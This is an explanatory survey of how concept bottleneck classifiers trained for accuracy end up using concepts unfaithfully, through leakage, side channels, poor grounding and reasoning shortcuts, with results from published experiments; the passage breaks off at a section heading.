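# Unfaithful concept use in concept bottleneck models trained for accuracy

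## What does a concept bottleneck model promise?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first estimates whether each item on a list of human-named concepts is present in the input, then predicts a label from those estimates. Given a photograph of a crow, for example, a CBM for birds might output 0.97 for "black wings", 0.88 for "black bill" and 0.02 for "red belly", and from these numbers predict the species "American crow". Each number is a concept score, the model's estimate of whether the concept is present. The user sees the scores along with the species, and the scores serve as the stated reasons for the label. Here, "stated reasoning" refers only to these scores, since a CBM does not write out its steps in sentences as a language model does in a chain of thought.

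The model consists of two functions. The concept predictor g maps an input x to k concept scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a label, so that y = f(g(x)). In the basic design, f has no other input, so everything the label depends on must pass through these k named scores, hence "bottleneck". Usually g is a large neural network and f is small, often a single linear layer. A person can look up that layer's weights to see, for example, how much "black wings" counts towards "crow" and against "gull".

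### From attribute classifiers to joint training

Computer-vision researchers were building classifiers of this kind in 2009. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits of a face, such as hair colour, age group and eyeglasses. A final classifier used the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. This cut the best previous error rate on a standard set of real-world face photographs by 23.92%. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, proposed using existing detectors for attributes such as shape and colour to recognise a new animal from a description, without training images of it. To test this, they assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes.

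Neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon overtook these systems in accuracy, and it came to seem that using named concepts made models less accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out to show that the drop in accuracy could be small. Their method turns almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a loss that pushes each unit towards its concept. Training requires the true concept values c as well as the label y, but at test time the model needs only the input.

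They compared three ways of training the two parts. In the table, L_C is the concept loss (how far the scores are from the true concepts, summed over concepts) and L_Y is the label loss, both summed over the training examples.

| Training | What g minimises | What f minimises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
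| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time as g |

Under independent training, f is trained on true concepts and isn't exposed to g's mistakes until the model is in use. Sequential training lets f adapt to those mistakes. Joint training also lets the label loss change the concept scores, and the weight λ sets how strongly the concept loss constrains them. With a very large λ, joint training approaches sequential training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) points out that at λ = 0, nothing makes the k units represent the concepts they are named after, and the model is an ordinary black box.

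The form in which g passes concepts to f also matters. A hard concept is a yes-or-no value, 1 or 0. A soft concept is a continuous score, such as 0.97 or 0.55. Some models pass on logits, the unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function converts to values between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues used logits in their sequential and joint bird models. They found that the joint model had an error rate of 19.9% with logits and 22.4% with probabilities, and suspected that the sigmoid makes optimisation harder. A continuous number can carry more information than a yes or no, and training for accuracy can lead it to carry information about the label. Later designs can pass on even more information. For example, a concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by learned vectors as well as a score. It shows the user the score but predicts the label from the vectors.

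### The results of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on two tasks. One used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The other used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, where the label is a four-level severity grade from 0 to 3 and the concepts are ten clinical measures such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE). The standard network has the same architecture but no concept loss, so its concept errors come from probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a model's internal values to test what information they contain.

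| Model | Species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade RMSE | Knee concept RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |

Joint training understandably looked attractive. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points under independent training but only 2.4 under joint training, and the joint model's concept scores were if anything slightly better. On the knee task, joint and sequential training tied, and both beat the standard network. The joint model's concept error was a little higher there, but Koh and colleagues saw no overall trade-off between label accuracy and concept accuracy.

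The team tried several values of λ and reported the joint model with the highest task accuracy (the share of labels it got right) among those with high concept accuracy (the share of concepts it got right). For birds, this gave λ = 0.01, so an error on any one concept counted a hundredth as much as an error on the species. The team also cleaned up noisy bird annotations by giving every bird of a species the same concept values, so a network that recognises the species can work out the concepts from it, instead of using the concepts to work out the species.

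### Inspection and correction

Koh and colleagues needed competitive accuracy, but their aim was a model whose predictions a person could question and correct. In their example, a radiologist grading a knee can inspect the concept scores and learn, say, that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if its score for joint-space narrowing had been low. If she sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can replace that score with the true value and let the model recompute the grade. This replacement is called an intervention. It only changes a number inside the model, so a better prediction afterwards doesn't show that the concept causes arthritis. Swelling, for example, might merely accompany the disease, and correcting its score could still improve the prediction.

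*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) restated these promises as three requirements. Users should be able to tell which concepts matter for a label (interpretability), predict the label from the concepts alone (predictability), and improve predictions by supplying true concept values (intervenability). All three presuppose that each score measures the concept it is named after and that the predicted label depends on the scores. Koh and colleagues proposed concept accuracy as an estimate of how well scores align with true concepts, but their own experiments showed that task and concept accuracy together do not determine how well interventions work.

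The promise also assumes that the list of concepts captures the information in the input about the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a concept set as complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, where I is mutual information, Y the label, X the input and C the true concepts. This means that once you know the true value of every concept, seeing the input should add almost no information about the label. For example, a list without "scales" is incomplete if the task is to identify reptiles.

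Incomplete concept lists were a problem from the method's start. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) collected 64 attributes for 20 kinds of object and found that a cat and a dog could share every one of them. A simple classifier given the true attributes, rather than predicted ones, told the classes apart with only 74% accuracy. To fix this, they added 1,000 unnamed attributes defined by arbitrary splits of the data, such as cats on one side and dogs on the other. The bottleneck models of the 2020s have the same problem. On a version of CUB cut to 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga measured a task accuracy of 47.6% for an independently trained model. A developer can accept such a figure, find more concepts, or let the label predictor use information that no concept expresses. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the last option is often necessary, because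 complete lists are rare in practice and few people will use an inaccurate model.

### Four ways in which concept use fails

The label predictor can bypass the concept scores through a side channel, a path that carries unnamed information from the input alongside the concepts. Koh and colleagues suggested adding one when the concept set is incomplete, but warned that it might also carry information about a named concept, so that one could no longer cleanly intervene on that concept alone. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single unnamed unit encodes the label and a linear label predictor can use that unit alone. The predictor's weights are then easy to read, but they show that the concepts "whiskers" and "tail" played no part in the answer "cat".

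Even with every side channel closed, the label can depend on more than what the concepts mean, because the scores themselves can carry extra information. Leakage is information in a concept's representation, about the label or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept value carries. For example, a user would read scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both as "yes, black wings", but they are different inputs to the label predictor, and the difference can encode the species.

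A score can also be right for the wrong reason. Farhadi and colleagues warned that a "wheel" classifier trained on photographs of cars, buses, trains and motorbikes, where metal surrounds every wheel, may learn "metallic" instead and then fail on a wooden carriage. The true correlation between the two attributes was 0.71 in their training images and 0.17 in a second set with different objects, but the two classifiers' predictions on the second set still correlated at 0.56. Such a score lacks grounding, meaning that it does not depend on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept. In bird models, Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced the "leg color" score and found that the maps did not pick out the leg, though they acknowledged that the mapping methods might be partly responsible. High concept accuracy does not rule out this problem if the test photographs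 share the misleading correlation, as Koh and colleagues note in a footnote.

Finally, the learned concept may not be the named one. A poorly grounded "wheel" score at least agrees with wheels on familiar pictures, but where concept labels are scarce or play little part in training, a unit named "wheel" can encode something else entirely. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case, using random combinations of a network's internal values as concepts. Label predictors built on them could still reach competitive accuracy.

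Task accuracy detects none of this, as a small invented case makes plain. Suppose a test set holds 100 photographs each of crows, ravens and gulls, and a CBM has two concepts, "black wings" and "wedge-shaped tail". Crows have only the black wings, ravens have both features and gulls have neither, so the concept set is complete and a model that uses it properly can label all 300 pictures correctly. So can each of these:

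- A model with a side channel that encodes the species. Its concept scores are correct, and its label predictor gives them a weight of zero.
- A model whose "black wings" score is 0.9 for crows, 0.7 for ravens and 0.1 for gulls. The label predictor separates the species by that one number, and the tail score has no effect.
- A model whose "black wings" score drops whenever there is water in the background. Every gull in the test set happens to be at sea.
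- A model in which the unit named "black wings" tracks the tail and the unit named "wedge-shaped tail" tracks the wings. Its label predictor has learned the rule with the two exchanged.

Measuring concept accuracy would reveal the problem only in the model whose two concept names were swapped, because that model gets both concepts wrong on every crow. In the other three models, every score falls on the correct side of 0.5.

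### What "faithful" means

Researchers use "faithful" for several different properties of a CBM, and a model can have one without the others. Some mean that the concept scores match the image. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, question the faithfulness of models whose predicted concepts do not fit the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues define a similar idea precisely, calling the concept layer faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the task's data. That definition concerns only g, so the model above that ignores its correct scores would meet it. The model that detects water would also meet it, as long as the gulls in the task's data are at sea.

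Others look at the step from concepts to label. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that keeps only the concepts contributing most to a prediction and checks whether the prediction survives. It then removes those concepts and checks whether performance falls further than when random concepts are removed. A model whose concept names had been swapped could do well on both parts. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *FVLC*, treat faithfulness as the stability of concepts and predictions under perturbations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) considers explanations that language models write about themselves, and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. A CBM can be checked more directly, since anyone can change a concept score and see what happens to the label.

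*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) gives the account closest to what the radiologist needs. It requires that the model detect the concepts properly and that their representations be free of leakage. From here on, faithful concept use means that the label follows from the displayed concepts and that those concepts match their names. Bypassing and leakage violate the first condition, while poor grounding and misnamed concepts violate the second. Grounding requires more than proper detection, because a score can be correct on every test image and still come from the background.

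Both conditions can be partly met. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness may be unrealistic and that a graded one would be more useful. CBMs support this argument. If a model uses its concepts wherever they help, and a side channel only for what an incomplete concept list leaves out, its concepts partly explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks such a partial explanation is well worth having, and it is more useful than a list of correct concept scores that the label predictor ignores.

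## Why does rewarding accuracy put extra information into concept scores?

Joint training minimizes a single total loss for both parts of a CBM, so the model can do slightly worse on the concepts if that makes it much better at predicting the label. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs whose concepts are "fur" and "tail". Every cat and dog has both, so the true concept values carry no information about the species. The concept scores can still carry that information if the concept predictor scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

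### What the encoding costs

Suppose that half the animals are cats and that both losses are cross-entropies, so a prediction that gives probability p to the correct answer has a loss of −ln(p). If both concepts score 0.95 on every animal, the concept loss is −2 ln(0.95) = 0.1026 per animal. Because the scores are the same for every animal, the label predictor can do no better than give each species a probability of 50%, which makes the label loss −ln(0.5) = 0.693.

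Suppose "fur" scores 0.96 and "tail" scores 0.94 on cats, with the scores swapped on dogs. A label predictor can compute the probability of "cat" as σ(w × (fur − tail)), where σ is the sigmoid function and w is a weight. The difference fur − tail is 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, so with w = 300, the correct species gets a probability of σ(6), or 99.75%.

| Fur and tail scores, cats | Fur and tail scores, dogs | Concept loss | Label loss | Concept accuracy |
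| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1026 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 0.96, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.1027 | 0.002 | 100% |

Raising one score by 0.01 reduces the concept loss almost as much as lowering the other by 0.01 increases it, so the concept loss barely changes. The net increase grows with the square of the shift and is about 0.0001 here. Joint training multiplies this increase by λ, so the encoding lowers the total loss unless λ is above roughly 6,200. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds.

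The common practice of penalising large weights would discourage a weight of 300. But many CBMs pass on logits instead of probabilities, and the same encoding then needs a much smaller weight. The logits of 0.96 and 0.94 are 3.18 and 2.75, so a weight of 14 separates the species just as well. Pushing both scores closer to 1 doesn't prevent this, because the logits of 0.999 and 0.998 are even further apart.

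Gradient descent can produce this code by chance, without anyone designing it. Suppose the label predictor starts with a slightly positive weight on the difference between the "fur" and "tail" scores. The label loss then pushes the "fur" score up and the "tail" score down on each picture of a cat, and does the reverse on each picture of a dog. As these changes accumulate, the difference predicts the species better, so its weight grows and the push gets stronger. The concept loss barely opposes this, because its slope in this direction is zero when the two scores are equal.

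Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual objective doesn't penalise a unit for carrying more than its concept. Training raises I(Z; C), the information that the unit Z carries about its concept C, but doesn't limit I(Z; X | C), the information that Z carries about the input X once C is known. In the worst case, one unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

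### Knee models with a single concept

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for this effect by removing concepts. They trained knee X-ray models whose bottleneck held just one of the ten clinical measures. They used Koh and colleagues' λ of 1 and trained each model from five random starting points. For comparison, they trained a label predictor on the true value of the same concept, which they called a concept oracle. If a model's score carries only what its concept means, the model should do about as well as the oracle and no better. The table gives the RMSE on the severity grade.

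| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Every joint model beat its oracle by a wide margin, and using one concept instead of all ten raised the joint model's error by at most 0.08. The true value of the tenth concept was one of the two least useful for predicting the grade, with an oracle error of 0.80, yet the joint model built on that concept had the lowest error of the ten, 0.44. Koh and colleagues' standard network, which has no concept loss, had the same error. The score labeled as that one clinical concept evidently contained the model's whole estimate of the grade.

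The joint and sequential models had the same data and the same single concept, but differed in whether the label loss could change the concept score, so the gap between them is good evidence that label gradients cause leakage. The sequential models matched or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, by about 0.05 on average, so their scores also seem to contain information that the true values don't, although Margeloiu and colleagues were broadly right to describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle. Some of this extra information may be harmless. The clinical measures are graded in steps, and a continuous estimate of joint-space narrowing can be finer than the grade a radiologist recorded. The added detail is still about joint-space narrowing, even though it counts as leakage under the strict definition.

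The same team tested whether the bird models gave each concept the right importance. They measured importance with integrated gradients, which divides a prediction among its inputs by tracking how the output changes as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. They then compared each model's importances with those from a label predictor that received the true concepts. They measured agreement with R², the share of variation in one set of values that the other accounts for. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. Between the sequential and joint models, it was only 0.07.

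Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the models use concepts as proxies for label information. Their evidence is weaker than the knee result because the 112 bird attributes overlap heavily, so quite different weightings can predict the same species. The team also gave no R² for two models of the same kind trained from different starting points, and label gradients can't explain why the sequential model fell so far short of full agreement.

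A later experiment on CUB gives more direct evidence for the role of label gradients. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained one design with and without the label loss. With the label loss, a probe recovered the species from the concept scores with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. So training for label accuracy can reduce concept accuracy more than it does in the example of the cats and dogs.

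### Leakage without label gradients

Concept scores can carry extra information about the label even after sequential training, which finishes the concept predictor before the label is used, so label gradients can't be the only cause. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The label was whether a digit is even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so a label predictor given their true values can only guess, with 50% accuracy. The team trained the concept predictor, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on its two probabilities, reaching 69% accuracy on the label.

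This is possible because a network trained to output "no" for every image still gives different scores for different images. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and the "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. That position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The scores therefore contained rough information about each image's appearance, which the label predictor used. Here, the reward for accuracy affects only the label predictor, which learns to use whatever differences the scores contain.

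A concept predictor trained without any positive examples has arguably learned no concept. *GlanceNets* (2022), which proposes an alternative to CBMs, describes a version of the test that avoids this problem. The concept predictor trains on real 4s and 5s, and the parity classifier then uses the predictor's scores for the other eight digits. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler case with an easily learned concept. Its data points come from four clusters in a plane, centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is true of the upper two clusters. The label is 1 for the clusters at −1 and 2, and 0 for the others, so knowing the concept does not help predict the label.

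A concept predictor for these points learns a boundary near height 0, and its score depends on how far a point lies from that boundary and on which side. The cluster at −2 therefore gets a lower score than the cluster at −1, although the correct answer for both is "no". All four clusters get different scores, so a label predictor can learn which score goes with which label. In Lockhart and colleagues' tests, the label predictor looked up the three nearest training examples and took the majority label. It was right 85.6% of the time with continuous scores and 49.5% with yes-or-no values, averaged over 20 runs. When the team repeated the parity test with 3 and 4 as the absent digits, accuracy was 67.3% with continuous scores and 50.5% with yes-or-no values.

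Mahinpei and colleagues give another example where the concepts are relevant to the label but too coarse. Each point has two features and belongs to one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two labels cuts across the concepts. A label predictor trained on the true concepts was right 74.5% of the time. A sequential CBM reached 95.9%, even though its concept predictor identified the correct concept for only 87.0% of the points. A network that skipped the concepts and used the two features directly reached 99.3%. When the team plotted the three concept scores, the points kept their original layout, slightly bent.

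How much information leaks depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In the same example, passing the scores through a sigmoid lowered the CBM's accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, because the sigmoid distorted the layout and made the boundary harder to learn. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a CBM's label accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a connection between concept and label. For example, a score for "increased tremors" could predict Parkinson's disease even if tremors and the disease aren't closely related in the data.

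### When a concept is missing

Extra information can help the label predictor more when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent numbers, x, y and z. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are. The input is seven features computed from the numbers, and all the models in this experiment used joint training.

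Without the third concept, the label is certain when x and y have the same sign and equally likely to be positive or negative when they don't. Knowing only the two true concepts therefore limits accuracy to 75%. The corresponding limit for the area under the curve (AUC) is 0.875. The AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly these limits, but a CBM with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999.

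The team then tested how well each unit's output predicted each concept. Since the concepts are independent, a unit that encodes information only about its own concept should have an AUC of about 0.5 for the others. The table shows the results at λ = 0.1.

| CBM | Own concept | The other named concepts | The missing concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three concepts | 1.00 | 0.63–0.67 | none missing |
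| Two concepts | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Two concepts and a spare unit (named units only) | 1.00 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

The units were impure even with a complete concept list, so leakage does not require a missing concept, although a missing concept made it worse. The AUC of 0.75 does not prove that the units encoded z itself, because the label also predicts each concept with an AUC of 0.75. A unit that carried the label would give the same result.

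Mahinpei and colleagues had hoped that the spare unit would encode the missing concept and leave the two named units free of information about it. The spare unit's AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between trials, and they concluded that it had failed to align with the concept. That conclusion is uncertain, because an unnamed unit can encode a concept in reverse, which gives an AUC near 0. The evidence from the named units is clearer, because their AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69 show that they still carried information about the missing concept.

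Accuracy also depended on λ, the strength of the concept loss. With two concepts and no spare unit, it stayed above 90% for every λ up to 0.1 but dropped significantly when λ was large. Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern on CUB, where models that limit leakage lost more accuracy as he removed concepts.

Leakage can also help a developer find out which concepts the list lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues imagine a shop where people buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of each fruit sells, so "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict a sale as yes-or-no concepts. If continuous scores for them predict sales well, the developer has a reason to look for the extra information in those scores, and might replace the two concepts with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple". The new concepts would predict sales perfectly without leakage.

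### Hard and decorrelated concepts

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the code in the example of the cats and dogs, since 0.96 and 0.94 both become 1. It also reduced accuracy to chance in Lockhart and colleagues' experiments with clusters and digits. But hard (yes-or-no) concepts can still carry a lot of unintended information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this using concepts with no meaning. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values, and each concept recorded which side of a plane the image was on. The task was again to tell even digits from odd ones, this time among 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table compares the true yes-or-no answers with the continuous scores of a sequentially trained model, averaged over ten runs.

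| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from continuous scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

The difference between the columns is leakage, and it grows from 3 to 14 percentage points. In the middle column, the label predictor receives only true concept values, so there is no leakage in the strict sense. That column shows a separate problem, which rounding can't fix. A hundred arbitrary yes-or-no facts are enough to predict an image's label fairly often, even though none of them means anything to a person. Saralajew and colleagues similarly point out that CUB's training data give each species a single list of concept values, so even hard values can identify the species as surely as its name would.

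Another approach makes the concept representations uncorrelated, so that none can stand in for another. Concept whitening, a 2020 method, does this while aligning each named concept with one dimension of the network. Mahinpei and colleagues used it on the digits 1 to 6, with the label "less than 4". They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". The trained model passed the method's own purity checks, yet a small separate network could predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

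Part of the explanation is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then u and u² have zero correlation, even though u completely determines u². Each dimension in this model is also a map of values across the image, while the purity check uses one summary number per map. The extra network received the full maps, but the final layer of Mahinpei and colleagues' model received only an average of each map. The 95% therefore measures what the maps contain and overstates what the label could depend on.

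The final layer still had misleading weights. It gave the "is a 1" dimension a weight of 0.874 and the "is a 2" dimension 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally for the label. The team reported a single trial, which it chose because both concepts had aligned well, unlike in most trials.

### Separating the causes

These experiments are small and early. Most of those from 2021 and 2022 use digits or artificial data and simple networks, so they establish that leakage can happen and say little about how much of it larger models have. Many of them also have several possible causes at work at once. The joint knee models, for example, combine label gradients, continuous scores and a drastically incomplete concept list. Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative about causes:

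| Comparison | What changes | Cause it isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margeloiu and colleagues: joint and sequential knee models with the same concept | Whether the label loss can alter the score | Label gradients |
| Lockhart and colleagues: continuous and rounded scores for clusters and digits | The form of the score, with no label gradients | Continuous scores |
| Mahinpei and colleagues: three concepts and two, both with joint training | Whether the list is complete | Incomplete concept list |

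None of these isolates a label predictor that is too simple for the task. To see why that matters, consider a hall lamp with a switch at each end, which is lit when exactly one switch is up. A CBM looks at a photograph of both switches, scores "left switch up" and "right switch up", and predicts whether the lamp is lit. The concept list is complete. But a linear label predictor, which can only add up weighted scores and compare the total with a threshold, gets at most three of the four switch positions right from the true values. Joint training can get around this by bending the scores:

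| Switches up | Left score | Right score | Sum | Lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Off |
| Left only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | On |
| Right only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | On |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Off |

Now the rule "lit if the sum is above 1.25" is right every time, and every score is on the correct side of 0.5. The concept predictor has done a computation that the label predictor could not, and each score depends on both switches. This is awkward for CBMs, because developers often choose a linear label predictor so that people can read its weights.

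Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, tested this cause along with the others. They measured leakage by comparing the information a score carries about the label, or about other concepts, with the information in the true concept value. To test the label predictor, they added non-linear terms to the rule that produces the label in three artificial datasets, while keeping the predictor linear. Its accuracy on true concepts fell from 100% to between 69% and 86%. Leakage rose in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and λ, and a strong concept loss generally did not make up for it.

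They also removed concepts from five datasets, including CUB and a set of skin-lesion images, and found more leakage in 14 of 15 combinations. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and when λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the label properly. The lowest achievable leakage was higher with logits than with probabilities, as expected if a more expressive score leaves more room for extra information.

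Havasi and colleagues point to a further cause in the concept predictor. Most CBMs score each concept separately, so they cannot represent that an animal has either fur or scales but never both. If a blurred photograph gets 0.5 for each, treating the two as independent gives a 25% chance that the animal has both. A label predictor trained on the continuous scores can learn that this pattern means "one or the other", and so recover the relationship that the concept predictor could not represent.

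An incomplete concept list and an overly simple label predictor both lower the accuracy that the predictor can reach on true concepts, so low accuracy alone doesn't show which is the cause. Parisini and colleagues suggest training a series of increasingly flexible label predictors on the true concept values. If accuracy improves along the series, the original predictor was too simple, and if even the most flexible one does badly, the list is incomplete.

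## Can a model be right about every label and wrong about the concepts?

Leakage can occur even when every training image comes with its true concept values. Collecting those values takes a lot of work, because someone has to check every concept in every image, so some developers train with few or none. The model must then learn what each concept means from the labels, which often fit several meanings equally well. A reasoning shortcut is a mapping from inputs to unintended concepts that still yields every correct label.

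### Sixteen readings of two switches

The hall lamp from earlier is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up. Suppose the developer builds this rule into the label predictor, and the concept predictor outputs hard values for "left switch up" and "right switch up". The training photographs show all four combinations of switch positions, but each photograph is labeled only "lit" or "off".

| True position | Lamp | Readings that give the correct label |
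| --- | --- | --- |
| Both down | Off | Both down, or both up |
| Both up | Off | Both down, or both up |
| Left up only | Lit | Left up only, or right up only |
| Right up only | Lit | Left up only, or right up only |

Two readings of each position give the correct label, and the choice for one position doesn't restrict the others, so 2⁴ = 16 deterministic readings have perfect label accuracy. Only one is intended. One of the other 15 gets both switches wrong in every photograph. Another gives "both down" whenever the lamp is off and "left up only" whenever it is lit, so it never marks the right switch as up.

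Concept labels reduce the number of possible combinations. If someone annotates the photographs with both switches down, the first row has only one possible reading and 8 combinations remain. Annotating a second position leaves 4, a third leaves 2, and a fourth leaves 1. Annotating only the left switch would work equally well, because its position, the lamp and the rule together determine the position of the right one.

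This failure differs from leakage because the label follows from the displayed concepts by the correct rule. A person who checked the reasoning would find no mistake, but the concepts don't mean what their names say. Rounding the scores doesn't help, since they are already yes or no. Some shortcuts also count as leakage under the strict definition, such as the one in which "left switch up" encodes the lamp. The shortcut that reverses both switches doesn't count, because each unit carries exactly the information in its own switch. A test for extra information would not detect it.

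### Where the ambiguity comes from

Most of the theory concerns neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network recognises concepts and logical rules derive the label from them. Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso, Andrea Passerini and colleagues at the University of Trento developed much of it. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that shortcuts arise whenever the rules let the correct label follow from wrong concepts, because the wrong concepts can then give the same accuracy as the right ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) adds that, in general, labels alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, trace observations of the problem back to 2018.

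In the group's standard example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model can follow this rule perfectly while classifying pedestrians as red lights. The mistake becomes dangerous if a developer reuses the concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency and so could hit a pedestrian.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave a formula for counting the deterministic solutions with perfect accuracy:

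N = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

Here g is a combination of true concept values, α(g) is the combination the model reports, and β is the rule. The sum counts the mappings α that get every label right. For the lamp, 16 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings do. The count also depends on the data. If no training photograph shows both switches up, the model can report any combination for that position, and the count rises to 32.

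The same paper works out how several remedies restrict α. Applied to the lamp, the restrictions give these counts:

| What the developer adds | Readings left |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16 |
| True concepts for one position | 8 |
| True concepts for two positions | 4 |
| A second label, "at least one switch is up" | 4 |
| A requirement that different positions get different readings | 4 |
| Separate processing, so that each score depends only on its own switch | 2 |

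The second label identifies "both down" and "both up" but doesn't distinguish the left switch from the right, because swapping the switches changes neither label. Processing each switch separately leaves only the intended reading and the one that reverses both switches, so a single annotated position would then be enough to choose between them.

Such counts quickly become impractical for larger tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single example shows that shortcuts exist, but no known method can always rule them out quickly. The paper gives an algorithm that decides the question exactly and a second procedure that, when shortcuts are found, adds constraints until none remain.

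More training on the same labels doesn't help either. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that gradient descent can't move a model away from a shortcut it has learned, because the loss is already as low as possible. To separate the intended concepts from others that fit the labels equally well, the paper uses one labelled image per digit. One image can be enough only if the network groups the other images of that digit with it.

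Without any concept labels, a model should be uncertain about which reading is correct. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) aims for equal probability on every reading that can't be distinguished using the data. For a photograph with the lamp off, that means 50% for "both down" and 50% for "both up". A model that scores each switch independently can't represent this. Two separate scores of 0.5 give each of the four positions a probability of 25%, so the predicted chance that the lamp is lit is 50%, and the label loss is high. Training therefore pushes the model to favour one reading, although the data support both equally.

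### When the model also learns the rule

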